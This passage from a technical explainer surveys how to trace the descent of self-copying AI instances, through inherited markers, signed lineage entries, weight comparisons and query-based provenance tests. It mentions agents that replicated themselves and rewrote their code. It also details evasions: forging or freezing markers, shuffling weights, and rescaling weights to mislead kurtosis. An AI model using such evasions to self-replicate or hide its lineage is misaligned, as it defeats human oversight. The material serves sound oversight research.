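In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) measured this distance in small simulations of 100 organisms over 500 generations, with no selection and evenly spaced one-bit values. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

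| One-bit values in the marker | Mean triplet distance |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.373 |
| 16 | 0.191 |
| 32 | 0.095 |
| 64 | 0.021 |

Each doubling of the marker's length at least roughly halved the error, and with 64 bits the reconstruction got about one triple in fifty wrong. Results with eight-bit markers also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.240, so a single tree built from them could be nearly right or close to worthless.

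In the wafer-scale paper, Moreno and colleagues draw practical advice from a separate 2024 comparison of marker settings. One-bit values gave good trees with only 96 bits per organism. Keeping denser records of recent history worked better than spacing records evenly in most conditions, so they suggest splitting the marker equally between the two when the conditions are uncertain. Storing the marker in a fixed block of memory was about as accurate as using the older lists.

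The remaining errors are systematic. Moreno and colleagues explain in their comparison with direct tracking that false matches make lines look more closely related than they are, so the splits in a reconstructed tree are on average too recent. A researcher can calculate the expected size of this error and subtract it. When values are deleted, separate splits that fall into the same gap merge into one split with many branches. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, tested whether such errors affect what researchers can learn about selection from the shape of the tree. Low-resolution reconstructions biased some of the usual measures of shape, while high-resolution ones reproduced them faithfully. A laboratory that plans to use tree shape as evidence of selection should therefore first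 test its marker on a run with a known tree.

### Hundreds of thousands of processors

The method's largest tests ran on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip built for AI work. For their 2024 paper, Moreno and colleagues used a version with 850,000 processors. Each processor has only 48 kilobytes of memory and links directly only to its neighbours, so keeping a central log of every birth is impractical. They gave each simulated organism 64 one-bit values and a generation counter. With 32 organisms on each of 562,500 processors, a run of a million generations took just under a minute. Trees built from samples of 10,000 organisms differed, as expected, between populations with only harmful mutations and populations in which helpful mutations could spread.

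The researchers checked the accuracy of the reconstructed trees in a smaller trial on nine emulated processors. Each founder received a random 16-bit tag that its descendants inherited unchanged, which showed which organisms were related. The reconstruction mostly grouped organisms with the same tag, but it also showed some unrelated founders as moderately related. The researchers had expected this from one-bit values, which match by chance half the time in unrelated lines. Linking unrelated founders would be a serious error in an investigation, but giving each founder a long random value would prevent almost all such false links and take only a few bytes.

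Tracking roughly halved the speed of the emulated simulation, from about 47,000 to 24,000 generations per second. The slowdown was this large mainly because each organism was hardly more than a single number, so there was little else to compute. Starting a language model takes far more computation, so appending a random value would not noticeably slow it.

Building the tree was the slow step until 2025. When some markers have lost a value that others still hold, the program must consider every branch the value could have belonged to, and the possibilities multiply with each gap. Singhvi and colleagues added shortcuts that let the program skip the missing positions permanently. This cut the time for 10,000 organisms from 15 minutes to about 3 seconds, and a billion organisms took under three hours on a large server.

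Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues then showed in *Trust, but Verify* (2026) how well the method copes with missing and damaged data. They simulated 226.1 million organisms for 5 million generations and kept the markers of 1.1 billion, about one in a million of all that had lived. During the project, part of the chip began to garble its exported data, which affected 0.03% of the samples. The researchers could exclude that region and keep using the chip for the two months it remained in service. Unlike a lost log entry, a lost marker removes only one sampled organism, because its relatives carry the same early values. The researchers also noticed in the trees that many lines of descent drifted from the bottom of the chip to the top, which led them to find an error in the simulation, a small bias in how organisms moved between processors.

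### Where an AI instance could carry the marker

All these experiments used simulated organisms, not language-model agents, so the method's accuracy for AI instances is unknown. Moreno and colleagues come closest, remarking that such tracing could extend to digital media and computer viruses. The way agents copy themselves does suggest what would be easier and harder.

The markers would need little space. The deepest family in the Toronto worm experiment reached generation 7, so its longest marker would have held eight values. At 128 bits each, these would take up 128 bytes, with practically no chance of a false match and no need to delete anything. One-bit values would be a poor choice because D and E would end up with identical markers half the time. A marker made of long values is in effect a list of unique names for an instance and all its ancestors. Zhu and Wang's design for revoking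 permissions uses a similar list but tracks the labels in a central ledger, whereas random values need no central issuer.

Finding a place for the marker is harder. A simulated organism has one genome, which it must copy to reproduce, but an AI instance consists of several files that may be copied separately or not at all.

| Place | The child gets the marker if | The marker is missing or wrong if |
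|---|---|---|
| Harness | The parent copies its own program files | The child installs a fresh harness, or an update replaces the files |
| Configuration file | The parent copies its settings | The parent writes new settings, or many instances start from one template |
| Memory file | The parent passes on its notes | The child starts with an empty memory, or the model rewrites the notes |

A marker attached to the weights would have disappeared in the Palisade runs where agents downloaded the weights again instead of sending their own. The documentation of hstrat, the open-source software for the method, describes the marker as a neutral annotation that makes a simulation easier to observe without affecting its outcome. A marker stored in a language model's memory might not be neutral, because the model reads its memory and could act differently as a result. The model may also delete the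 marker as meaningless characters when it tidies its notes. A separate file that the harness copies but never shows to the model would be safer.

Some children also have more than one parent. The basic method assumes a single line of descent, so one marker can't correctly place a child whose memory combines notes from C and E. For simulated organisms that mix their parents' genes, hstrat allows a separate marker on each gene. An AI instance could similarly carry separate markers for its harness, its prompt and each set of notes. These might then correctly trace the harness to C and half of the memory to E.

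The parent, the child's harness or the launcher can append the new value. If the parent does it, a faulty parent can give all its children the same value. If the harness does it at start-up, an ordinary restart adds a value even though no copy was made, and a child that crashes before this step never gets one. If a running virtual machine is cloned, both clones are already past the start-up code, so they carry identical markers until one restarts. In a laboratory, the launcher is the best choice because it can add the value before the child runs and enter the same value in the spawn record. The values should come from the operating system's random-number generator, because a generator with a fixed seed could give two exact copies the same value and language models are poor at picking random numbers.

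Markers also don't remove the need to record instances that fail. If D stops without having children and someone wipes its files, its marker is lost. The evolution researchers address this by collecting "fossils", samples taken throughout a run. Singhvi and colleagues report early signs that fossils also make the tree more accurate for living organisms. A laboratory with a few hundred AI instances can save each instance's marker at startup.

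### Dropped, frozen and forged markers

In the simulations, the surrounding program updates the marker and the organisms can't interfere. But an AI agent that controls its own machine can edit any file on it, and could disable the marker without intending to hide. The Toronto agents rewrote their own code after failed attacks, and a rewrite could remove the part that appends values because it seems to do nothing.

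If B drops its marker and starts a new one with the value 9b, D carries 9b 0c and E carries 9b d8. The tree still groups D and E correctly but shows B as the founder of an unrelated family. If B also removes the code that creates markers, D and E have none, and the investigator must rely on other evidence.

If B instead freezes the marker, so that its descendants copy it but add nothing, then B, D, E and any children of D and E all carry 3f a2. The whole branch looks like one instance that somebody restarted several times. But freezing is easy to notice if the investigator finds two members of the branch running at once, because with 128-bit values, two properly marked instances would never have the same marker. The frozen marker also still connects the branch to A.

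Forgery does more damage. The values aren't secret, so any instance that can read a marker can copy it. F could replace its own marker with D's, append e1 and present 3f a2 0c e1 to look like D's child. If different people were responsible for B and C, F's actions would appear to trace back to the wrong person. E could cut its marker back to 3f and append a new value to pass as a child of A. Mismatched markers don't prove that two instances are unrelated either, because an instance that changes its first value looks unrelated to its own parent.

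After the chip fault, Moreno and colleagues suggested adding a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the data, so that a reader can recognise damaged samples. A checksum would also catch accidental damage to an AI instance's marker, but not forgery, because a forger can calculate a correct checksum for the false marker.

### Signing each value

Digital signatures would make forgery much harder. In one possible scheme, every instance has its own private and public key. When B starts D, B signs a short entry containing D's new value, D's public key and a hash of the marker so far:

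entry for D = Sign_B(hash of B's marker, D's value, D's public key)

The investigator begins with A's public key, which must come from a reliable source. A's signature confirms B's key, B's signature confirms D's, and so on to the end of the marker. Web browsers check website certificates in much the same way. The keys and signatures would add roughly 100 bytes per generation, which is a lot for a simulated organism with 48 kilobytes of shared memory but negligible for an AI agent.

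F could no longer pass as D's child, because it would need an entry signed with D's private key, and E would likewise need A's private key to pass as A's child. Changing an early value would break the signatures that depend on it.

All this assumes that no child inherits its parent's private key. Secure hardware can ensure this on a laboratory's own machines, but not on a stranger's server. F could also present D's signed marker, unchanged, as its own. An investigator can test a running instance by asking it to sign a fresh random number, which F can't sign as D without D's key. A seized disk can't be tested this way, so the marker on it may have come from anywhere.

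As with spawn records, an entry can be false even if its signature is valid. For example, B can sign an entry for an instance that C started. Signatures also don't prevent B from starting a child without giving it an entry, or an instance from deleting its marker and creating a new key as though it were a founder.

If the launcher signs the entries instead, with a key that no agent can reach, agents can't issue entries for each other. Copies made outside the launcher get no entry of their own, but many would still carry the marker their parent had when it left the controlled system. The last valid entry would then show which registered instance's files the copy came from, but not whether that instance copied itself or somebody stole its files.

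## Inferring descent from model weights

When copies carry no markers and nobody kept a log, an investigator who has their weight files can compare them. The comparison is informative only if somebody changed the weights between copies. The usual changes are fine-tuning, *merging* (combining the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging), *pruning* (removing weights or whole layers to make a model smaller) and *quantisation* (storing each weight with fewer digits). All four leave much of the original model in place, and several tests can detect what remains.

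### What a file hash settles

The first step is to compute a hash of each weight file. If two hashes match, the files are identical. Either one is a copy of the other or both are copies of a third, because separate training runs would not end with the same billions of numbers. The check takes minutes. Comparing the hash with those of public releases can also identify the model.

Hashes don't measure similarity, though, and even saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. Hashing each layer separately helps when fine-tuning adjusts only a few layers, because the others still match. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every layer, so the investigator needs a test that tolerates differences.

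### Testing for a shared random start

Before training begins, a developer fills a new model's weights with random numbers, which training adjusts without removing every trace of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models' weights share an origin. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two models started from separate random draws. Models with separate starting weights therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

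The result is a *p-value*, the probability of a similarity at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. Calculating it by training many unrelated models for comparison would be far too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues instead rearrange a model's *hidden units*, the thousands of small computing elements inside each layer. The order of these units is arbitrary, so swapping two of them along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. If the swap had happened in the random starting weights, ordinary training would have produced exactly this rearranged model. Training was therefore as likely to produce a shuffled version of the model as the model itself.

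1. Measure how similar model 1 is to model 2, comparing weights in the same position.
2. Shuffle model 1's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat this until there are 99 shuffled versions.
4. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as similar to model 2 as the original is. If there are *k* of them, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/100.

If the models are unrelated, the original is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 versions, so the p-value is exact. If model 2 descends from model 1, its units are still in the inherited order. Shuffling destroys the match, so the original ranks above all 99 shuffled versions and the p-value is 0.01.

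A faster version of the test avoids the lower limit of 0.01 on p-values. It pairs each hidden unit of model 1 with a similar unit of model 2. If the models are related, most units pair with the unit in the same position, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. A standard formula gives the probability that a random pairing would follow the original order so closely. Combining the results from all layers can produce extremely small p-values.

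Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share Llama-7B's design and have known histories. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The tests identified every related pair, and the faster version gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could store. One of the related models was Llemma, a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, which is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Those two rounds of training used roughly 700 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's own training. Comparing the models' next-word predictions was less reliable. By that measure, the unrelated model Amber was closer to Llama 2 than CodeLlama was.

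The p-values of unrelated pairs spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should, so the conventional cut-off of 0.05 would wrongly flag about 7 of the 141 unrelated pairs. An investigator who compares one seized file with a million public models needs a far stricter cut-off, since even a cut-off of one in a million would give about one false match. True relatives in these tests had p-values so low that a much stricter cut-off would have missed none of them.

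### Disguised and dismantled models

A thief can easily defeat the exact test by shuffling a stolen model's hidden units after fine-tuning. The shuffle removes the inherited order without changing any of the model's answers.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that ignores the order of the hidden units. In many current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. The researchers conjecture that, in general, reordering the gate weights across units without reordering the up weights the same way would break the model. Their test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once by the gate results and once by the up results. The two matchings agree if the models are related and coincide only by chance if they are not.

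This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as p-values would be, and all 69 related pairs again scored near zero. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts to test whether close similarity would cause a false alarm. The lowest result across four stages of training was 0.027, far above 10⁻³⁰⁸. To imitate a determined thief, they took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 blocks of hidden units in turn with one trained from scratch to behave the same way. The weakest result was still around 10⁻²⁶.

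The test can also compare individual parts of two models. Meta had reported that it started Llama 3.2-3B from a pruned Llama 3.1-8B. The larger model has 32 blocks and the smaller one has 28, and Zhu and colleagues tested all 896 pairs. They counted any p-value below 0.0001 as a match, a threshold at which chance would produce about 0.09 false matches across all the pairs. The matches showed which block of the larger model each block of the smaller one came from. In the first block, Meta appears to have kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, drawn from across the whole range. A similar comparison of StripedHyena-Nous-7B with Mistral-7B found some inherited parts and others with no detectable relation. When a model has several parents, these part-by-part results are more useful than a single score for the whole model.

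Zhu and colleagues point out that the tests don't show which of two related models descends from the other. Two models fine-tuned from the same original also test as clearly related as a parent and its child.

### Building a tree from weights

An earlier method does try to find the direction of descent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen developed it in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) to map the models on Hugging Face. They found that about 60% of those models came with no useful information about their origin. The method needs a measure of how close two models are, a measure of which one descends from the other, and a way to join the models into a tree.

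For closeness, it subtracts one model's weights from the other's, layer by layer, and averages the size of the difference:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*L*) Σ ‖*u*ₗ − *v*ₗ‖

Here *u*ₗ and *v*ₗ are the weights of layer *l* in the two models, and *L* is the number of layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.

Distance is the same in both directions, so the method also computes each model's *kurtosis*, which rises with the share of extreme values among the weights. For one layer with weights *w* and mean *μ*, it is

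E[(*w* − *μ*)⁴] / (E[(*w* − *μ*)²])²

and the model's score is the sum over its layers. In the experiments, the score rose while a model learned from broad data and fell while it specialised in a narrow task. Among specialised models, the parent should therefore score higher than the child.

A *minimum directed spanning tree* then joins the models. Among all sets of arrows that start from one founder and give every other model exactly one parent, this tree has the lowest total score. Each arrow's score is the distance between its two models, plus a penalty if the parent has the lower kurtosis. Horwitz and colleagues set the penalty at 0.3 times the average distance.

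Suppose an investigator finds three specialised models, X, Y and Z, with kurtosis scores of 60, 62 and 57. The three distances below average 4, so the penalty is 1.2.

| Arrow from parent to child | Distance | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y → X | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| X → Y | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| X → Z | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Z → X | 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Y → Z | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Z → Y | 5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Three models can form nine possible trees. The tree that runs from Y to X to Z has the lowest total score, 3 + 4 = 7. Making Y the parent of both others gives 8, and making X the parent of both gives 8.2. For larger collections, the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm finds the lowest-scoring tree without listing them all. It selects the lowest-scoring incoming arrow for each model and then breaks any loops that result.

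The choice of founder depends heavily on the kurtosis scores. If X scored 62 and Y scored 60, the method would choose a tree with X as the parent of both Y and Z, even with the same distances.

Horwitz and colleagues counted an arrow as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction. They got 94% right in a collection of 105 fully fine-tuned models, and 96% to 100% where the fine-tuning had used LoRA, which adds a small correction to some of the layers. For LoRA they replaced the distance with a measure of how complex that correction is. In a deeper tree of 121 models over five levels, accuracy was 79%. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 89% to 85% in another collection, and quantising half the models lowered it by less than one percentage point. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they got one arrow wrong, making version 1.4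 a child of 1.3 when the two are siblings.

These were all image models, so accuracy could differ for language models. The user must also know what kind of training each model had. The later Stable Diffusion versions were trained further on broad data, so the researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule for them. Someone could probably mislead the method with little effort. Multiplying a unit's "up" weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters the kurtosis of its weights. Horwitz and colleagues did not test this kind of tampering.

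Missing models are a bigger problem for an investigation. The algorithm joins only the models it has, so if X and Z are siblings and their parent is missing, it will still draw an arrow from one to the other. Inherited markers, by contrast, can reveal an ancestor nobody has found. The tree also allows only one parent per model, although in a small trial the researchers identified both parents of every merged model by comparing it with candidate parents.

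### Choosing between possible parents

Sometimes the investigator already has a list of suspects and only needs to know which one is the parent. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, test each candidate by trying to predict the child's outputs from it. The prediction for an input *x* is

*f*ₚ(*x*) + ∇*f*ₚ(*x*) · (*θ*_c − *θ*ₚ)

where *f*ₚ(*x*) is the candidate's own output, ∇*f*ₚ(*x*) describes how that output responds to small changes in the weights, and *θ*_c − *θ*ₚ is the difference between the child's weights and the candidate's. The true parent should give the closest prediction. Yu and Wang also trained a neural network to pick out parents. In a demonstration with 300 networks, it correctly found every parent, grandparent and great-grandparent.

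In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that this approach relies on the fine-tuning data, which a thief is unlikely to hand over. They also consider a fraud in which someone obtains a model's grandparent and presents it as the parent to claim credit for the model. Their method has three steps.

1. Construct a third model with weights *θ*₀ + *θ*ₚ − *θ*_c, where *θ*₀ is the parent's random starting weights. This model represents what fine-tuning changed.
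2. Give all three models the same test inputs and convert their responses into lists of numbers.
3. Use a small trained network to combine the child's list with the third model's, and measure how closely the result matches the parent's list.

The reasoning is that what a child model retained and what it changed should together account for what its parent had learned. In families of ResNet-18 models, which are small image classifiers, scores clustered at 0.83 to 0.88 for true parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored between 0 and 0.20. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore accept the parent and reject the grandparent.

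The right cut-offs vary with the type of model. In another family of classifiers, grandparents scored only a little above 0.2, about as high as some unrelated models in the ResNet-18 families. Setting the cut-offs accurately requires similar models whose history is already known, and the owner of the supposed parent must supply its starting weights and suitable test inputs. These requirements are realistic in an ownership dispute, but less so when an investigator finds copies of unknown origin on a server.

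### Intrinsic fingerprints

An *intrinsic fingerprint* is a property that a model has without anyone adding it and that its derivatives tend to keep. Two older fingerprints use only the weights. PCS compares all the weights directly, while ICS compares combinations of weights that stay the same when someone shuffles the hidden units. Two methods from 2026 instead record what happens inside a model as it processes a set of test prompts.

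The first is AttnDiff, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *ATTNDIFF*. It examines *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. It uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as statements that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each of the model's hundreds of attention components, AttnDiff subtracts one prompt's attention pattern from the other's and keeps three numbers that summarise the difference. It then checks whether two models react alike across the 60 pairs.

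*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the second, TrFP. A language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, which each layer modifies. At every layer, TrFP records how much the layer changed the list relative to its size, how this change compares with the previous layer's, and how far the list has moved from its starting point. With 200 prompts, the fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes.

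Tang and colleagues compared these methods on the same models. A score of 1 means two fingerprints are identical. Each range covers three comparisons.

| Comparison | PCS | ICS | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning (Vicuna, 370 million tokens) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heavy fine-tuning (Llemma, 700 billion tokens) | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pruning from 7 to 1.3 billion weights, then more training | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
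| Quantisation | not applicable | 0.01–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Merging of three models | 1.00 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Unrelated models, average | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The older measures work well after light fine-tuning or merging but can miss a descendant after heavy fine-tuning or pruning. PCS also fails if someone shuffles the model's units, which cut its score for an otherwise unchanged Llama model to 0.04. Unrelated models score close to zero on the older measures, so a high score is strong evidence of descent. AttnDiff recognises nearly every descendant, but in this comparison it also gave high scores to unrelated models. At a cut-off of 0.5, it correctly rejected only 28.6% of the unrelated pairs, while TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly.

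Zhang and colleagues report much better results for AttnDiff, with unrelated models scoring below 0.23 in their main comparison. Part of the disagreement may come from the formula AttnDiff uses to compare fingerprints. Tang and colleagues applied this formula to two independent sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 values, and got a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001. AttnDiff also did less well in its own larger test than in the main comparison. At a cut-off of 0.25, it classed all 36 related models as related, but its precision of 0.82 implies that it did the same for 8 of the 33 unrelated models.

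Each group tested its own method against its rivals' and chose its own prompts, so neither set of figures is conclusive. An investigator should first use the same prompts to score some models known to be unrelated, then compare the suspect model's score with theirs. Unlike the p-values from the independence tests, a similarity score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a probability of error.

The prompts should also stay secret. Tang and colleagues trained two models to evade TrFP, knowing the full method but not the owner's prompts. The score fell almost to −1 on the attacker's own prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's. When Zhang and colleagues let an attacker see 12 of AttnDiff's 60 prompt pairs, the score on those 12 fell from 0.99 to 0.74, but the score on fresh pairs was still 0.99.

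### Copies that nobody changed

None of these methods can determine the order of descent among exact copies. Their hashes and kurtosis are identical and the distance between them is zero, so every possible tree scores the same.

A single change to the weights narrows the possible family trees. Suppose that in the family of A to F, B fine-tuned its own weights before it started D and E, and every child received its parent's current weights. Hashes of the weights then divide the six instances into two groups, one with A, C and F and the other with B, D and E. If A is known to be the founder, the second group must descend from the first. There are three ways to connect the members of each group and nine possible links between the groups, which leaves 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 of the original 1,296 trees. The weights can't reduce this further, because they would be the same if D had done the fine-tuning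 and then started B.

Weights also record a model's descent, which may differ from the descent of the instances that run it. Matching weights would link two copies of the Toronto worm to each other, but just as strongly to every other downloaded copy of the same public model. In Palisade's experiments, Claude agents installed Qwen weights, which contained no trace of Claude.

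## Testing descent by questioning a model

An investigator can often send questions to a copy on someone else's server without being able to read its files. The answers are evidence of descent because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, so a child model tends to answer like its parent. The investigator can compare the unknown model's ordinary answers with those of possible parents. If the owner of the original model trained a secret answer into it, called a *planted fingerprint*, the investigator can also check whether the unknown model gives that answer.

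A model's answers are weaker evidence of descent than its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the difference to randomness, since a model's outputs vary between queries while its weights stay the same.

### Agreement with a suspected parent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a four-step test that uses only the first token a model produces after each prompt.

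1. Write some hundreds or thousands of short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Send the prompts to the unknown model, the suspected parent and several *control models*, which are similar models that are clearly not ancestors of the unknown one.
3. For the suspected parent and each control, calculate the share of prompts on which its token matches the unknown model's.
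4. Test whether the suspected parent's share exceeds every control's by more than chance would explain.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Two of the pre-trained models in the study gave the same token on 64% of the prompts.

Suppose the unknown model agrees with the suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the best control on 55%. If the two shares came from separate sets of prompts, the standard test would give

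*z* = (0.62 − 0.55) / √(2 × 0.585 × 0.415 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

where 0.585 is the average of the two shares. Chance alone would produce a *z* this high about 7 times in 10,000.

In fact both shares come from the same prompts, so the data are paired. Some prompts are easy, and all three models agree on them. Only the prompts on which one model matches and the other doesn't can separate the two. Suppose that both match on 500 prompts, only the suspected parent on 120 and only the control on 50. The totals are still 620 and 550, but the paired test gives

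*z* = (120 − 50) / √(120 + 50) ≈ 5.4

which is far stronger evidence. The first formula understates the evidence whenever the two models tend to match on the same prompts.

Testing many candidates weakens the evidence, because one of them may agree closely with the unknown model by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.001 for 50 comparisons and 0.0005 for 100. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. When there are several possible parents, they find the candidate or control that agrees most with the unknown model. If it is a control, they report no parent. If it is a candidate, they name it as the parent only if its agreement is significantly higher than that of every other candidate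 and control.

The evaluation used two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 100 models derived from 10 pre-trained ones, with 1 to 4 billion weights each. The other had 383 models derived from 57 smaller and more varied ones. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
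|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. Precision fell because, with enough prompts, even a slight similarity from shared training data becomes statistically significant. A tiny p-value therefore rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but not other causes of similarity. For example, two independent medical models may agree closely because both learned from medical texts. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent had the highest agreement in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other, so more prompts alone would probably not identify many of the remaining parents.

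The choice of controls matters just as much. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. General-purpose controls make any two coding models look related, while a control descended from the suspected parent can hide a real relationship.

Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of queries to the unknown model from 3,000 to about 500, with similar accuracy, by choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed most, although the p-values are then no longer exact. They assume that nobody has altered the model to evade the test. Agreement between two models is also the same in both directions, so other evidence, such as release dates, must show which came first.

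### Returning several possible sources

A test that looks for a single best match can fail when several of the candidates are ancestors of the unknown model. If its parent and grandparent agree with it about equally often, neither is a clear best match and the test reports no parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of possible sources instead.

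1. For every prompt, record the distance between the unknown model's answer and each candidate's.
2. Find the candidate whose average distance is lowest compared with the rest of the pool, measured in standard errors.
3. For each prompt separately, shuffle the distances among the candidates, then repeat step 2. A thousand such shuffles show how low the best score gets when no candidate is special.
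4. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a score as low as the real one, move that candidate into the set and start again with the others. Otherwise stop.

Shuffling within each prompt preserves the pairing of the data. Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the probability that the set contains every true source in the pool reaches at least 95%. They tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. Performance levelled off at 15,000 to 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors. Sending that many queries to someone else's service could be expensive or attract attention.

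The guarantee limits only how often the set misses a source, so a set that listed every candidate would satisfy it. Keeping unrelated models out depends on a clear gap in similarity, and when the unknown model had at most one ancestor in the pool, larger pools brought in more lookalikes from the same model family. The set also doesn't show which member is the parent and which the grandparent. Qiu and colleagues see this kind of tool as a way to narrow the list of candidates for experts to examine, and it is better suited to that than to supporting an accusation.

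### Drawing a tree from answers

An older method arranges many models in one tree. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. They treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible answer as a variant of that gene. The similarity of two models is

*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²)

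where *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is the probability that model 1 gives answer *a* to prompt *g*, and each sum covers all prompts and answers. The distance is −log *S*. Suppose there is one prompt, which model 1 continues with "the" half the time and "a" half the time, while model 2 always writes "the". Then *S* = 0.5 / √(0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.71, and the distance is about 0.35.

Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model. They compared the first four characters of each answer when models divided words into tokens differently.

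An algorithm called *neighbour joining* then turns the distances into a tree. It joins two models, replaces them with an inferred common ancestor, recalculates the distances and repeats this until everything is connected. Joining the closest pair each time would often be wrong, because a heavily fine-tuned model can be far from its own sibling. The algorithm instead joins the pair with the lowest value of

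*Q*(*i*, *j*) = (*n* − 2) × *d*(*i*, *j*) − *R*(*i*) − *R*(*j*)

where *n* is the number of models left, *d* is the distance between two of them, and *R* is the sum of a model's distances to all the others. Suppose W and X are siblings, Y and Z are also siblings, and X and Z have changed a lot.

| | W | X | Y | Z | Sum (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| X | 5 | – | 6 | 9 | 20 |
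| Y | 3 | 6 | – | 5 | 14 |
| Z | 6 | 9 | 5 | – | 20 |

W and Y are the closest pair, but *Q*(W, Y) = 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22, which is higher than *Q*(W, X) = 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24. *Q*(Y, Z) is also −24, and all other pairs score −22. The algorithm therefore finds the true siblings.

To check the method, Yax and colleagues took nine models from the Mistral family whose makers had disclosed their origins. They ran it on only the five that had no descendants among the nine. It recovered the correct tree, including the branching points of the four ancestors left out. With prompts about code instead of mathematics, the tree's shape was still right but its root was misplaced. Neighbour joining produces a tree without a root, so choosing the founder is a separate and less reliable step.

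The method works less well when ancestors are among the models tested. The algorithm comes from biology, where common ancestors are usually extinct, so it puts every model at the tip of a branch. Mistral 7B is the ancestor of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B, but it appears at a tip beside them, as though it were another descendant. In a family of AI instances, ancestors would normally be among those tested, since a parent often keeps running after it starts a child. Even if every copy in the family of A to F had been fine-tuned, the tree would show A, B and C as relatives of D, E and F, not as their ancestors. A tip on a very short branch may be an ancestor, but sampling noise can lengthen or shorten branches.

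Yax and colleagues also applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It mostly grouped them by known family, but it mixed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which have different developers. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The researchers analysed chat services separately because these add hidden text to every prompt, which changes the answers. The same problem arises when questioning an AI agent, because its harness usually places instructions and memory before the question.

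*One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares single-token answers from 165 models on OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. The comparison placed a model in its documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It also showed that a service sold as a company's own flagship model gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Such a test can expose a relabelled model, but it would often assign an unknown one to the wrong family.

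### Planting a secret answer

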